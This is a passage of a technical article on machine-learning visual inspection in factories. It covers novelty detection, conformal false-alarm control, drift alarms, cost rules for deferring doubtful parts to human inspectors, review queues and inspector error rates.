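On the same 16 images, the ensemble's ignorance estimate rose from 0.012 to 0.070 as the training set grew from 50 to 500 images per class, although more data should normally reduce ignorance. On the three-class task, the most accurate Bayesian model gave four wrong answers, but its ignorance estimate averaged only 0.0016. Those errors may have come from ambiguity, which the model estimated at 0.225.

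The researchers did not test any model on a defect type missing from its training data, though they could easily have shown the eight images of interrupted print to the model trained on fingerprints and smudges. They left testing the whole system, including deferral to a person, for later work. The study shows that a classifier can learn something useful from very few real defects, and that processing takes about half a second per shaver with the ensemble and one second with the Bayesian network. It provides no evidence that the uncertainty estimates would send the right shavers to an inspector.

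### Distance in feature space

PatchCore's anomaly score is a distance in feature space, and engineers can also use such a distance alongside a classifier. If a bracket lies far from every training image, the line sends it to an inspector, even if its class probability is high. This can catch a cracked bracket that every network in an ensemble classifies as good, provided the crack changes the features enough.

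The ordinary straight-line distance treats all features as equally variable and unrelated to one another, as Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma (2026), in *Mahalanobis PatchCore*, point out. In practice, some features vary more than others, and some rise and fall together. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

$$d(u,v)^2 = (u-v)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(u-v)$$

Here *u* and *v* are the features of two patches, and the covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies among good patches and which features vary together. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always move in the same direction. One new patch is a unit higher than a stored patch on both features, and another is a unit higher on one feature and a unit lower on the other. Both are at a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the stored patch, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03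 and 4.47, because good patches often vary in the first way and hardly ever in the second.

Ferrari and colleagues achieved a small gain on three industrial datasets of ampoules and vials, raising the mean AUROC from 0.981 to 0.986. On MVTec AD, their version kept most of PatchCore's performance while roughly halving peak memory use, from 5.41 to 2.78 GB. They changed both the distance formula and how the memory bank is built, but the results suggest that the choice of formula matters less than whether the features capture the defect.

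Feature distance misses a crack that resembles a normal edge or seam, because the bank already contains a similar patch. It can also miss a flaw that the pretrained network barely represents, or normal pieces in the wrong arrangement.

### A separate model of the training images

Another approach is to train a one-class model on all of the classifier's training images, both good and defective, and use it to check whether each new image belongs with them. Abbassi and colleagues summarised each image with 64 numbers from an autoencoder and a histogram of its colours, then trained an isolation forest on these summaries. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random, and an unusual image tends to end up on its own after only a few splits. They had no real shifted images to tune it on, so they used blurred, brightened or sharpened copies of the originals.

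The following table compares the isolation forest with the confidence limit on the same production images. It gives the share of the classifier's wrong predictions and the share of its correct predictions that each filter stopped, calculated from their results.

| Filter | Sticks: wrong predictions stopped | Sticks: correct predictions stopped | Bottles: wrong predictions stopped | Bottles: correct predictions stopped |
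|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence limit | 30% | 14% | 7% | 3% |
| Isolation forest | 43% | 24% | 77% | 51% |
| Both | 63% | 34% | 83% | 53% |

On the bottle line, where the lighting had changed, the isolation forest caught most of the errors that the confidence limit missed. It also stopped half of the correct predictions, because the classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image. It worked less well on the sticks, and Abbassi and colleagues conclude that this was because the stick images had shifted less. Another likely reason is that a smudge on a few letters barely changes a summary of the whole image. A small crack in a large part would pose the same problem.

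The filters were built to select training data. If the plants had instead used both filters to escalate parts, inspectors would have received 41% of the stick images and 63% of the bottle images from these periods.

An autoencoder can also detect unfamiliar parts on its own, since it reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly. Mascha (2023), in *VMLC*, describes such a system for laser welds at the lighting manufacturer Osram. The plant's classifier was trained on about 14,700 images, only about 4% of which showed defects, and in production it received unfamiliar images, such as some with two weld beads in one image. The system escalates an image if its reconstruction error exceeds the 97th percentile of errors on the training images.

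Mascha tested the reconstruction error on a mixture of familiar images and about 7,500 images from a second camera with different lighting and positioning. It scored 97.3% at detecting the second camera's images, compared with 80.8% for the classifier's own confidence and 50.6% for picking images at random, which is roughly the second camera's share of the mixture. This test was much easier than finding one new defect in an otherwise normal image, because a different camera changes the entire picture.

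### Controlling false alarms with good parts alone

Distances and reconstruction errors have no natural scale, so engineers have to decide which scores count as unfamiliar. One way is to set aside *n* good parts that played no role in building the detector. These are the calibration parts. The detector scores them, and each new part then gets a conformal *p*-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

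The count in the numerator is the number of calibration parts that score at least as high as the new part. If 2 of 99 calibration parts score that high, *p* = 3/100 = 0.03. The line flags the new part if *p* is no higher than a chosen level, such as 0.05.

This limits false alarms when the new good part and the calibration parts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. The new part is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 99 calibration parts, *p* is at most 0.05 only if the new part is among the top five of the 100, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only raise *p*, so they never increase the false-alarm rate. The argument works for any detector and any distribution of scores.

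With *n* calibration parts, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*n* + 1). For 99 parts that is 0.01, so a line with the level set at 0.5% would never flag a part, however abnormal. A level of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration parts.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of calibration parts that engineers might have drawn. With 99 parts and a level of 1%, the threshold is in effect the highest calibration score. If none of the 99 parts happens to score very high, the threshold is too low. For continuous scores, the actual false-alarm rate exceeds 1% for about 37% of possible calibration sets and exceeds 2% for about 14%.

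*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) uses a stricter method called a tolerance limit, which gives 95% confidence that the particular threshold chosen keeps the false-alarm rate below the target. This method needs more good parts. A target of 1% requires at least 299, and with 150 the lowest target it can support is 1.98%.

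With 150 calibration images and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the average rates in Deng's main experiment were between 4.8% and 6.8%. On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, one of six runs reached 12.3%. The method allows the rate to exceed the target occasionally.

None of this limits the number of missed defects. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy the guarantee at the 1% level and catch only 1% of the defects. In Deng's experiment, the detector with the best AUROC (0.974) caught 70.7% of the small point defects, with a range of 45.5% to 87.9% across image splits. PatchCore, on images from another optical method, caught 13.0% of these defects. Both detectors had false-alarm rates below 7%.

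The guarantee also doesn't cover shifted data. When the lamp ages, new good brackets are no longer exchangeable with those photographed under the old light. If the change raises their scores, all of them may get the lowest possible *p*-value, so the line flags every one. If it lowers the scores, there are fewer false alarms, but more defects may escape. Once engineers notice the change, they can restore the guarantee by collecting new calibration parts.

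### Grouping unknown patterns on wafers

Flagging a part as unfamiliar does not identify what is wrong with it. If thirty parts fail in the same new way, engineers want them grouped together, because one faulty machine may be the cause. Researchers have studied this problem on silicon wafers, which carry many chips. A wafer map shows which chips failed their tests, and failures from one cause often form a pattern such as a ring or a line.

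Open-set recognition allows a model to flag a pattern that matches none of its known classes. *Online Open-World Wafer Defect Discovery using Hyperdimensional Computing* (Zhao, Emami and colleagues, 2027) lists several earlier systems of this kind, going back to 2019. Some detect unknown patterns without grouping them, while others group them only after engineers have collected the whole dataset. The paper's own system, WaferHDC, groups unknown patterns as wafers arrive.

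WaferHDC first reduces each map to 202 measurements of where the failures are and what shape they form, and converts these into a string of 8,192 bits. It compares the string with those of normal wafers and sets aside any wafer that differs too much. If that wafer matches an established defect group, it joins the group. Otherwise it joins a similar provisional group or starts a new one. A provisional group becomes established only when it has enough wafers, they resemble one another closely, and they are clearly abnormal.

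In a test on WM-811K, a public wafer dataset, with all eight defect patterns withheld, WaferHDC set aside 93.5% of the defective wafers. Its most cautious version scored 56.8% for agreement between its groups and the true patterns, on a scale where random grouping scores about 0% and perfect grouping 100%. The best alternative scored about 43%. A more aggressive version put 76.4% of the defective wafers into a group, but also 3.2% of the normal ones. Where defects are rare, those normal wafers could easily outnumber the defective ones.

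The test was probably easier than inspection in a real factory, because each defect pattern appeared in its own phase of the stream. Several new patterns arriving at once would be harder to separate. Wafer maps are also simpler than camera images of parts.

Zhao and colleagues locate defects in microscope images of chips by comparing each region with the normal structure in the same image. They then group the defects by appearance, using labelled examples of known types to guide the grouping and estimate the number of new types. In both systems, an engineer still has to decide what each new group means.

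### Watching the stream as a whole

A small change in lighting may leave every bracket within the normal range of scores but still increase the number flagged. Suppose a dimmer lamp raises every anomaly score by half a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, a limit at the 97th percentile that flagged 3% of good brackets before the change will flag about 8% afterwards. In a batch of 50, about four brackets would be flagged instead of one or two, and those four may look no stranger than the brackets flagged before.

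A shift is much easier to detect in the batch's average score. If the scores are independent, the standard deviation of an average of 50 is √50, or about seven, times smaller than that of a single score. Factories have long used control charts that raise an alarm when an average moves three of its standard deviations from the normal value. Here that limit is 0.42 single-part standard deviations above normal. A shift of 0.5 would put about 70% of batches over the limit, so the alarm would probably come within a batch or two.

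The batch test is almost useless for finding a single bad part, so that requires a single-part test. One cracked bracket that scores five standard deviations above normal raises its batch's average by only 0.1, far short of the limit.

Batch tests also raise false alarms. Even if the parts have not changed, about one batch in 740 would exceed the limit by chance, or roughly one a day on a line that makes 50,000 parts a day. The real number may be higher, because consecutive parts often come from the same coil of steel, so their scores are not independent.

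Mascha combined this test with the single-part limit for the laser welds. In an experiment, he gradually shifted and rotated the test images and undid the distortion whenever the average reconstruction error of 50 images crossed the alarm limit. He calculated accuracy separately for good and defective welds and averaged the two, so that the rare defective welds counted as much as the good ones.

| When the distortion was corrected | Corrections | Average accuracy |
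|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 63.5% |
| At fixed intervals | 4 | 84.9% |
| When the reconstruction error raised an alarm | 4 | 96.2% |
| When the classifier's confidence raised an alarm | 14 | 96.2% |

Without any distortion, the accuracy was 97.1%. The classifier's confidence, averaged over a batch, revealed the drift, but using it required more than three times as many corrections. On a real line each correction may mean stopping production, and operators may lose trust in alarms that seem to have no cause. The distortion was artificial and affected only the position and angle of the images, so the experiment does not show how well the alarm would detect an ageing lamp.

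An alarm on the stream does not identify its cause, so Mascha's system first prompts a check of the camera and machines. If the alarm returns soon after a repair, the product or material has probably changed, and the system prompts retraining instead.

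## Deciding which parts go to an inspector

Reviews take an inspector's time, so a line needs a rule for choosing which parts to review. The usual approach compares the expected cost of a review with the expected cost of letting the model decide. This works if the model's probabilities are roughly right, but they may be badly wrong on unfamiliar parts, so those parts need a separate test.

### The cost of accepting, rejecting and reviewing

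C. K. Chow published the basic rule in 1970. Its simplest form assumes that every wrong decision costs the same and that a review always gives the right answer. If an error costs 10 times as much as a review, the line should send a part to the inspector whenever the model's most likely class has a probability below 90%. Researchers call this a "reject option", where "reject" means declining to decide, not scrapping the part. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes how a stricter limit leaves fewer errors among the model's own decisions but sends more cases to a person.

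A factory needs a more general version, because an escape usually costs far more than a scrapped good part and inspectors make mistakes too. If *p* is the probability that a part is defective, the three possible decisions have these expected costs:

$$C_{\text{accept}} = pE \qquad C_{\text{reject}} = (1-p)S$$

$$C_{\text{review}} = H + p\,m\,E + (1-p)\,f\,S$$

Here *E* is the cost of an escape, *S* the cost of scrapping a good part and *H* the cost of a review. The inspector accepts a share *m* of the defective parts and rejects a share *f* of the good ones. The line should make whichever decision is cheapest, so a review pays when *p* lies between two limits:

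$$\frac{H+fS}{(1-m)E+fS} \;<\; p \;<\; \frac{(1-f)S-H}{mE+(1-f)S}$$

Suppose letting a defective bracket through costs 500 euros, scrapping a good one costs 10 and a review costs 0.50. If the inspector rejects 5% of good brackets and misses 20% of defective ones, review is the cheapest option when the probability *p* that a bracket is defective is between about 0.25% and 8.2%. If the inspector misses only 2% of defective brackets, the range is about 0.20% to 46%.

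| Probability of a defect | Accept | Reject | Review, 20% missed | Review, 2% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 9.99 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 5.00 | 9.90 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 5% | 25.00 | 9.50 | 5.98 | 1.48 |
| 20% | 100.00 | 8.00 | 20.90 | 2.90 |
| 60% | 300.00 | 4.00 | 60.70 | 6.70 |

The inspector's miss rate hardly affects the lower limit, because nearly all the brackets there are good and most of the cost of reviewing them comes from the inspector's time and the occasional false reject. The miss rate matters much more for suspicious brackets. At a 20% probability of a defect, scrapping the bracket costs 8 euros on average, but a review by the weaker inspector costs almost 21, mostly from escapes. The plant should therefore use the inspector's miss rate on escalated parts, which may be higher than the overall rate because those parts tend to be harder to judge.

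### Setting the limits in practice

Many systems use round numbers as thresholds for review instead of basing them on costs. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) trained a classifier to recognise six types of defect on steel surfaces. The system sends an image to a person if the model's confidence is below 0.90 or if the scores of its top two classes are less than 0.10 apart. On about 270 test images, the model made two errors, and the system sent both to review. It also sent 235 images that the model had classified correctly, leaving 12% of the images for automatic decisions.

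The second condition had no effect, because if the top two probabilities are within 0.10 of each other, the higher one is at most 0.55, already below 0.90. The model was right on 99% of the images sent to review, despite confidence below 90% on each. It was underconfident, so temperature scaling with *T* below 1 would probably have raised its confidence enough to keep many of them out of review. At 0.50 euros a review, finding each error cost about 59 euros. That is worth paying if the error would have been a 500-euro escape, but not if it would have meant scrapping a 10-euro part.

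Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, choose two thresholds to suit a fixed number of reviews. Their work comes from matching database records, and they tested it on simulated probabilities with a perfect reviewer. They show that a system maximises accuracy by reviewing the cases with probabilities closest to 50%. With the bracket costs, reviews are most valuable when the probability of a defect is about 2%, where accepting and rejecting have the same expected cost. A bracket with a 50% chance of being defective should be scrapped without review. The paper's main objective, the number of true positives, would be a poor choice for a factory, because a line could maximise it by rejecting every part.

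These limits apply to probabilities, not anomaly scores. Engineers can use labelled parts to convert a score into a probability, but the result depends on how common defects are. Suppose a certain score is ten times as common among defective brackets as among good ones. If 0.1% of brackets are defective, a bracket with that score has about a 1% probability of being defective. If a worn die raises the defect rate to 1%, that probability rises to about 9%. With the weaker inspector, the right decision for the same bracket then changes from review to scrap.

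Setting a limit near 0.25% also takes a lot of data. Among 4,000 brackets with that probability of a defect, about ten would be defective, and the number could easily be a third higher or lower by chance.

Conformal prediction, used earlier to control false alarms, can set the limits from calibration data. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested it on 15 tabular datasets, mostly from finance, health and the environment. One covered failures in truck air-pressure systems, but none contained inspection images. For each case, the method lists every class that is plausible given the calibration data. The system uses the result if the list contains exactly one class, and a person decides if it contains both or neither.

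With a single calibration set for all cases, the method can reach 90% coverage overall while almost never including the correct label for the rare class. On the most imbalanced datasets, coverage for the rare class fell below 1%. Calibrating each class separately raised the rare class's coverage by 61.7 percentage points on average. To do this at a 5% error level, a factory needs at least 19 defective parts for calibration.

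Singh and colleagues also treat an empty list as a sign that a case is unlike the training data. With only two classes, however, their method depends entirely on *p*, and an empty list just means that *p* falls between two limits. If the model gives a cracked bracket a 99.9% probability of being good, the list will usually contain "good" alone.

### A cost rule tested on river temperatures

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tests this kind of cost rule on environmental data. Its classifier predicts whether the Columbia River will exceed 18 °C, a temperature that can harm migrating salmon. A missed warm day has a cost of 100, a false alarm 3 and an expert review 1. The costs are illustrative and the reviewers are simulated, but the imbalance between a missed warm day and a false alarm is similar to that between an escape and a scrapped part.

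Researchers compared a simple rule based on the classifier's confidence with a second model trained to predict the classifier's errors from six kinds of evidence, including disagreement between models and distance from the training data. The second model ranked the errors slightly better (an AUROC of 0.889 versus 0.869), but it cost more to use.

| Policy, over 1,208 familiar days | Share reviewed | Cost per day |
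|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic, threshold adjusted to the costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Trained error predictor | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Classifier's confidence (Chow's rule) | 31.0% | 0.416 |

A likely reason is that a predicted-safe day needs review if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%. The error predictor had only 1,195 training examples, with about 98 errors, which is too few to estimate such small risks well. The result also varied across 12 other classifiers, with the error predictor giving a lower cost than raw confidence for six and a higher cost for six. A plant could reasonably start with calibrated confidence and add a more elaborate error predictor only if it lowers the cost on later production data.

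Adjusting the automatic threshold gave most of the saving. It cut the daily cost by about 2.0, from about 2.6, and perfect reviews under Chow's rule saved only another 0.18. A plant that still accepts any part with less than a 50% probability of being defective should adjust that threshold before hiring inspectors.

To improve overall accuracy, the reviewer also has to be more accurate than the classifier on the cases sent for review. The classifier was right on about 93% of the days that the error predictor sent. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

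### Why unfamiliar parts need their own rule

Suppose the model gives a cracked bracket a 0.1% probability of being defective. Under the cost rule, the estimated cost is 0.50 euros for accepting it and at least 1.01 euros for reviewing it, so the line accepts it. If every bracket with such a crack is defective, the real cost of accepting one is 500 euros. The error comes from the model's probability, so better estimates of *E* or *S* would not have prevented it.

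Yu and colleagues saw this failure when they applied the river classifier to ten other measuring stations without retraining. The classifier was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, depending on the station. The confidence rule sent only 8% to 36% of days for review and was not the cheapest policy at any station.

They also tried a novelty test, which flags a day as unfamiliar if its measurements lie farther from the training data than those of 95% of the training days. It flagged every day at all ten stations. With perfect reviewers and no limit on their time, sending everything to review had the lowest cost at eight stations. But when reviewers could see only a fixed share of the days, the novelty test did little to identify which days most needed review. With half the days reviewed by experts who were right 95% of the time, the cost was 1.773, almost the same as 1.778 for confidence alone. A novelty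 test can show that the model's probabilities are unreliable without showing which parts are defective.

The novelty test should therefore take priority over the cost rule on a production line. Yu and colleagues instead raise the estimated risk of error to at least 50% for unfamiliar cases, which works in their system because it can only follow the classifier or ask for a review. With the three-way rule, this approach would scrap every unfamiliar bracket without review. At a 50% probability of a defect, scrapping a bracket costs 5 euros, while a review costs 50.75 euros with the weaker inspector and 5.75 euros with the better one.

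Scrapping every unfamiliar bracket would waste many good ones if the supplier had merely changed the coating. The 50% figure is a placeholder, and the cost rule considers only one part at a time. If the next 1,000 brackets have the same harmless coating, scrapping them costs 10,000 euros, while a few reviews could show that they are acceptable. Inspectors should therefore review the first few unfamiliar parts even when scrapping one of them would be cheaper.

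The order of the tests also affects which parts reach a person. In the shaver inspection system that Sapoutzoglou and colleagues propose, an anomaly detector first accepts every part with a low score, so an unusual part that scores low never reaches a person. The other parts go to a classifier, which sends uncertain cases to a person. A good part with a harmless new appearance may reach the classifier, but the classifier's only labels are three types of defect, so none is correct for that part. A person sees the part only if the classifier is uncertain.

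A novelty test also flags ordinary parts. If it flags 5% of good parts, a line making 50,000 good parts a day sends 2,500 of them to the inspector unnecessarily. At 0.5% the number is 250, but fewer of the unfamiliar parts will reach the inspector.

### Learning where the inspector does better

An inspector won't necessarily judge a low-confidence part correctly. Suppose a model misjudges 10% of scratched brackets and 2% of dented ones, while the inspector misjudges 15% and 1%. A confidence rule would mostly send the inspector scratched brackets, which the model judges more accurately. It would be better to send the dented ones, on which the inspector makes fewer errors than the model.

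Learning to defer uses records of how the classifier and the inspector performed to train the routing. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) describes training the classifier together with a second model, called the rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the inspector judges each part. The two models are trained to minimise total errors, counting the classifier's errors on the parts it keeps and the inspector's errors on the rest. The classifier can then specialise in parts that the inspector finds difficult. Engineers can also cap the share of parts that go to the inspector.

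An inspector may have information that the model lacks, for example from tilting a bracket under a lamp. The rejector cannot use that information, but it can learn which kinds of images tend to benefit from it. Training the two models together is difficult. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method is guaranteed to find a good pair, even when the models are linear and a perfect pair exists. They offer an exact method for moderately sized problems and an approximate one for larger problems.

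Training records take a lot of work to collect because each one needs the image, the human's decision and the true label. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the true label could come from at least three radiologists who did not supply the decision under test. A factory might use a laboratory measurement or a later functional test. If engineers treat the inspector's decision as the truth, the inspector appears to make no errors, and the rejector learns to send everything to review unless reviews carry a penalty or a cap.

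The rejector has no records of how well the classifier or the inspector performs on a new type of defect. If no bracket has ever cracked, it can only extrapolate from scratches and dents. If it leaves the first cracks to the classifier, the plant may never obtain an inspector's decision on one.

Learned deferral has given mixed results in tests under shifted conditions. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) describes tests on medical images with added noise or blur. With one method, lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes reduced the number of deferred images, when it was meant to increase it. Learned deferral also sent on some images that the model had classified correctly and kept some that it had got wrong. Yu and colleagues found that two simplified versions of learning to defer had high costs on familiar river data, at 1.048 and 1.310 a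 day. At the ten new stations, they sent 68% to 81% of days to review, and one of them had the lowest cost of any policy at two stations. Neither study tested a new class, such as a first crack, which would probably be harder.

Inspectors and their abilities also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) points out that the standard method assumes an expert's abilities stay the same. A rejector trained on last year's decisions from the day shift may send the wrong parts to the inspectors now working nights.

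Learning to defer is therefore most useful for familiar parts that inspectors and the model judge differently, provided the plant has independent labels. It doesn't replace the novelty test.

### Another image or a measurement first

Some doubtful parts do not need an inspector yet. A bright streak on a bracket may be a scratch or a reflection, and a second photograph with the lamp at another angle may show which, because a reflection moves with the lamp. A gauge can determine whether a hole is within tolerance, which an inspector could only guess from the photograph.

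A 2026 review of agent-based inspection, led by researchers at Hunan University, describes such a process. According to *工程·新视界｜从“报警”到“判断”* (2026), a notice on the Chinese science news site 科学网, the system records what it has observed about a part and which questions remain open. If the evidence is insufficient, it can take images from another angle or under different lighting, look up suitable normal examples and process documents, measure the part, or ask a person to check it. It then reassesses whether the combined evidence is enough to reach a decision.

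The same kind of cost calculation shows whether an extra image is worthwhile. Suppose a bracket has a 1% probability of being scratched, and a second image costs 0.05 euros. The image shows a mark on 90% of scratched brackets and on 20% of good ones. If the line accepts the unmarked brackets and sends the rest to the weaker inspector, the average cost falls from 2.00 to 1.65 euros, and only 21% of these brackets need a review.

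The saving comes with more escapes. If the inspector reviewed all of these brackets, about 2.0 defective ones per 1,000 would escape. With the second image as a filter, 2.8 escape, because the filter misses some scratches and the inspector misses some of the rest. A plant where an escape could injure someone may prefer to use the second image only to help the inspector.

The value of extra information also depends on who receives it. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, study systems that choose both an expert and a source of information for that expert. They show that a source is worth buying exactly when it is expected to reduce that expert's losses by more than its price. Their experiments cover fact-checking and buying extra data features, but the same principle applies to visual inspection. A photograph taken under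 low-angle light may help an inspector judge a scratch but be useless to a model that was never trained on such photographs.

A scratch on polished metal may be visible from only one direction, so a majority vote across several views could discard the one view that shows it. *Multi-View Reflective Surface Inspection via Semantic-Saliency Cross-Verification* (2026) avoids this by letting one view determine the verdict even if the defect is faint or absent in the others. Each extra view requires another pass through the model and can add false alarms. With 18 views and an independent 1% false-alarm rate for each, a rule that rejects a part on any single alarm would reject about 17% of good parts.

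The system in *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* takes 18 views of a reflective cylindrical part, one every 20 degrees as it turns. It then ignores any marks that written rules permit, based on their size, type, number and location. This reduced false rejects and added almost no delay, and the whole system was 27.3% faster per part than manual inspection. An engineer can trace which rule led to a rejection. A new type of defect may still pass inspection if it satisfies a rule written for harmless marks.

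If the camera can move, choosing the views carefully may save time. *ADClaw* (2026) compares evenly spaced views, views chosen to cover the most surface, and views aimed at suspicious areas. Aiming at suspicious areas appeared most useful when the system could take only a few images. For plants that make many different parts in small numbers, *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (2026) proposes a system that uses the specification to decide which features to measure, turns the part so that the sensor can reach them, and checks whether the measurements are sufficient.

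These steps are most useful for ambiguous parts. For an unfamiliar part, a second image may rule out a reflection, and a measurement may show that the part has the right dimensions, but neither shows whether a new coating is acceptable. If the lamp is failing, every further image taken under it will have the same fault. Photographing a known good bracket would reveal this, since its score would have risen too.

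### How many parts an inspector can review

If a line makes 50,000 parts a day and each review takes one minute, reviewing 1% of parts takes about 8 hours of work a day. Reviewing 10% takes about 83 hours, or roughly twelve inspectors working seven hours each. Reviewing the 88% that Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's rule sent to inspectors would take more than 700 hours.

The cost rule ignores this limit and sends every part for which review is the cheapest decision, even if that is three times as many parts as the inspectors can handle. Yu and colleagues prove that with time for only *k* reviews, the plant should choose the *k* parts with the largest expected savings. Each further review therefore saves less than the one before. With the weaker inspector, reviewing a bracket with a 2% probability of a defect saves about 6.80 euros compared with the better automatic decision. The saving is 1.00 euro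 at 0.5% and about 1.30 euros at 7%.

A line cannot rank the whole day's parts in advance, but it can get a similar result by raising *H*, the cost of a review, until the expected number of reviews fits the time available. Raising *H* from 0.50 to 3 euros narrows the range for review from 0.25–8.2% to about 0.9–5.9%. The line accepts parts below this range and rejects those above it.

Queues can grow even when inspectors have enough time for the average daily number of parts. If parts arrive at random and review times average one minute but vary widely, a standard formula for a single queue gives an average wait of one minute when the inspector is busy half the time, nine minutes at 90%, and nineteen at 95%. A line running around the clock makes about 35 parts a minute, so more than 300 parts go past during a nine-minute wait. An escalated part has to leave the conveyor and keep an identifying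 mark so that the inspector's decision reaches the right part.

Unfamiliar parts make matters worse because they often arrive together. If a new coating triggers the novelty test for one hour, about 2,080 brackets join the queue, which is 35 hours of work. An inspector who also reviews the usual 1% of parts would need more than two days of nonstop work to catch up.

### When the queue is full

The plant then has to hold the waiting parts, reject them, accept them or slow the line. The comparison below applies each choice to those 2,080 brackets, using the same costs as before.

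| Response | If all are good | If all are defective | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the parts | Storage and late delivery | Storage and late delivery | The storage area fills up, or somebody mixes held parts with accepted ones |
| Reject them | About 20,800 euros of wasted parts | No escapes | A harmless change can stop deliveries |
| Slow or stop the line | Lost output | Lost output, but fewer new defects | Managers may press staff to restart before anyone finds the cause |
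| Accept them | No loss | About 1.04 million euros of escapes | Recalls, injuries or lost customers |

Accepting the batch is cheaper than rejecting it only if the probability that the whole batch is defective is below about 2%. A full queue often means that something has changed, so this is a bad time to assume the probability is that low. The software may also accept parts by default, for example by releasing a part when no answer arrives in time. Engineers should choose the response to a full queue deliberately and test it, because the parts released this way are the ones the system flagged as doubtful.

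If there is room, holding the parts is usually the best first step. An inspector can then check a sample to find out why the parts triggered the test. Reviewing twenty brackets takes twenty minutes, and if all twenty are sound and have the same new coating, the coating probably caused the alarm. But even with a perfect inspector and a random sample, finding no defects in twenty brackets only shows, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 14% of the batch is defective. The other brackets still need an inspection that can find scratches and dents under the new coating.

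Stopping the line makes more sense than adding inspectors when the system keeps flagging parts as unfamiliar and a quick check suggests a problem with the machinery or the camera. If a lamp had failed, for example, extra inspectors would only be reviewing good parts until someone replaced it.

A more flexible approach adjusts the rule before the queue fills. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) argue that fixed thresholds for sending social media posts to human review work poorly because the numbers of posts and reviewers vary. Reviewers have spare time when few doubtful posts arrive, even as the system makes avoidable errors on other posts, and their reviews come too late when many arrive.

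The method sends a post to review only if the expected loss from relying on the model outweighs the delay that reviewing it would cause for other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, it did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. The analysis assumes that reviewers are always right and that posts stay online and do harm while they wait. A part set aside for inspection does no harm while it waits, so the method fits best on a line that cannot hold parts for long.

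A rule that considers only the current case will request too few reviews of unfamiliar posts or parts, because it ignores how the label can improve later decisions. Lykouris and Weng therefore give unfamiliar posts a separate queue with priority over the ordinary one, but allow only one post in it at a time so that it cannot take up all the reviewers' capacity. On a bracket line, the first bracket with an unknown coating would go to the inspector before those with borderline scratches, and later brackets like it would wait for the decision on the first.

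## What inspectors decide and how reliable they are

The cost examples above assumed that an inspector misses 2% or 20% of defective parts and rejects 5% of good ones. Inspectors in published studies often miss 15% or more of defective parts, so 2% is optimistic for most tasks. These studies mostly cover ordinary inspection, and error rates may be quite different for parts that a model flagged as doubtful.

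### How often inspectors are wrong

For *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, 82 working inspectors checked 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones. According to See, the study's author, the industry average for catching defective parts is 80%, and inspectors don't usually reject so many good parts.

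See's *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), a set of slides written while the experiment was still running, describes inspectors checking for tears, creases, misplaced foil and other defects on small foil tabs from components that help set off a detonation. The inspectors had at least a year of experience, practised until they reached 90% accuracy, and took about a minute per tab. Even so, their accuracy in the preliminary results ranged from roughly 10% for some defect types to 90% for others. An average miss rate can therefore hide a type of defect that inspectors almost never catch.

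Signal detection theory separates how well inspectors can tell good parts from defective ones from how readily they reject. It treats an inspector's impression of a part as a number that follows a bell curve, with a higher average for defective parts. The gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = z(\text{share of defective parts rejected}) - z(\text{share of good parts rejected})$$

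where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The Sandia averages give 1.04 − (−0.39), or about 1.4. With the same ability, inspectors who rejected only 5% of good tabs would catch only about 41% of the defective ones. This is a rough estimate, because it treats 82 people and eight defect types as one, but it suggests that the high scrap rate was the price of catching 85%.

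Many articles on inspection give an error rate of 20% to 30%. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, attributes this figure to a 1975 work by Drury and Fox. It adds that very simple accept-or-reject tasks can have an error rate as low as one in a thousand, and that misses are usually much more common than false rejects. In some studies, inspectors using a penetrating dye to look for surface cracks find only around half of them. *Cognitive factors in the close visual and magnetic particle inspection of welds underwater* (Leach and Morris, 1998) reports error rates of 47% for visual inspection and 24% for magnetic particle inspection. Because error rates vary so much between tasks, a plant can't take its own miss rate from the literature.

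Testing inspectors on the plant's own parts is probably a more reliable way to choose good ones than a short general test. Leach and Morris found that scores on tests of visual search and of finding hidden figures correlated strongly with performance. But in a much larger programme with more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners, which See and colleagues describe, no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the differences in accuracy.

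### Do inspectors agree with each other?

In an attribute agreement study, several inspectors judge the same parts at least twice without knowing which parts they have already judged. Engineers then compare each inspector's verdicts with their own earlier verdicts, with other inspectors' verdicts and, where possible, with a known correct answer.

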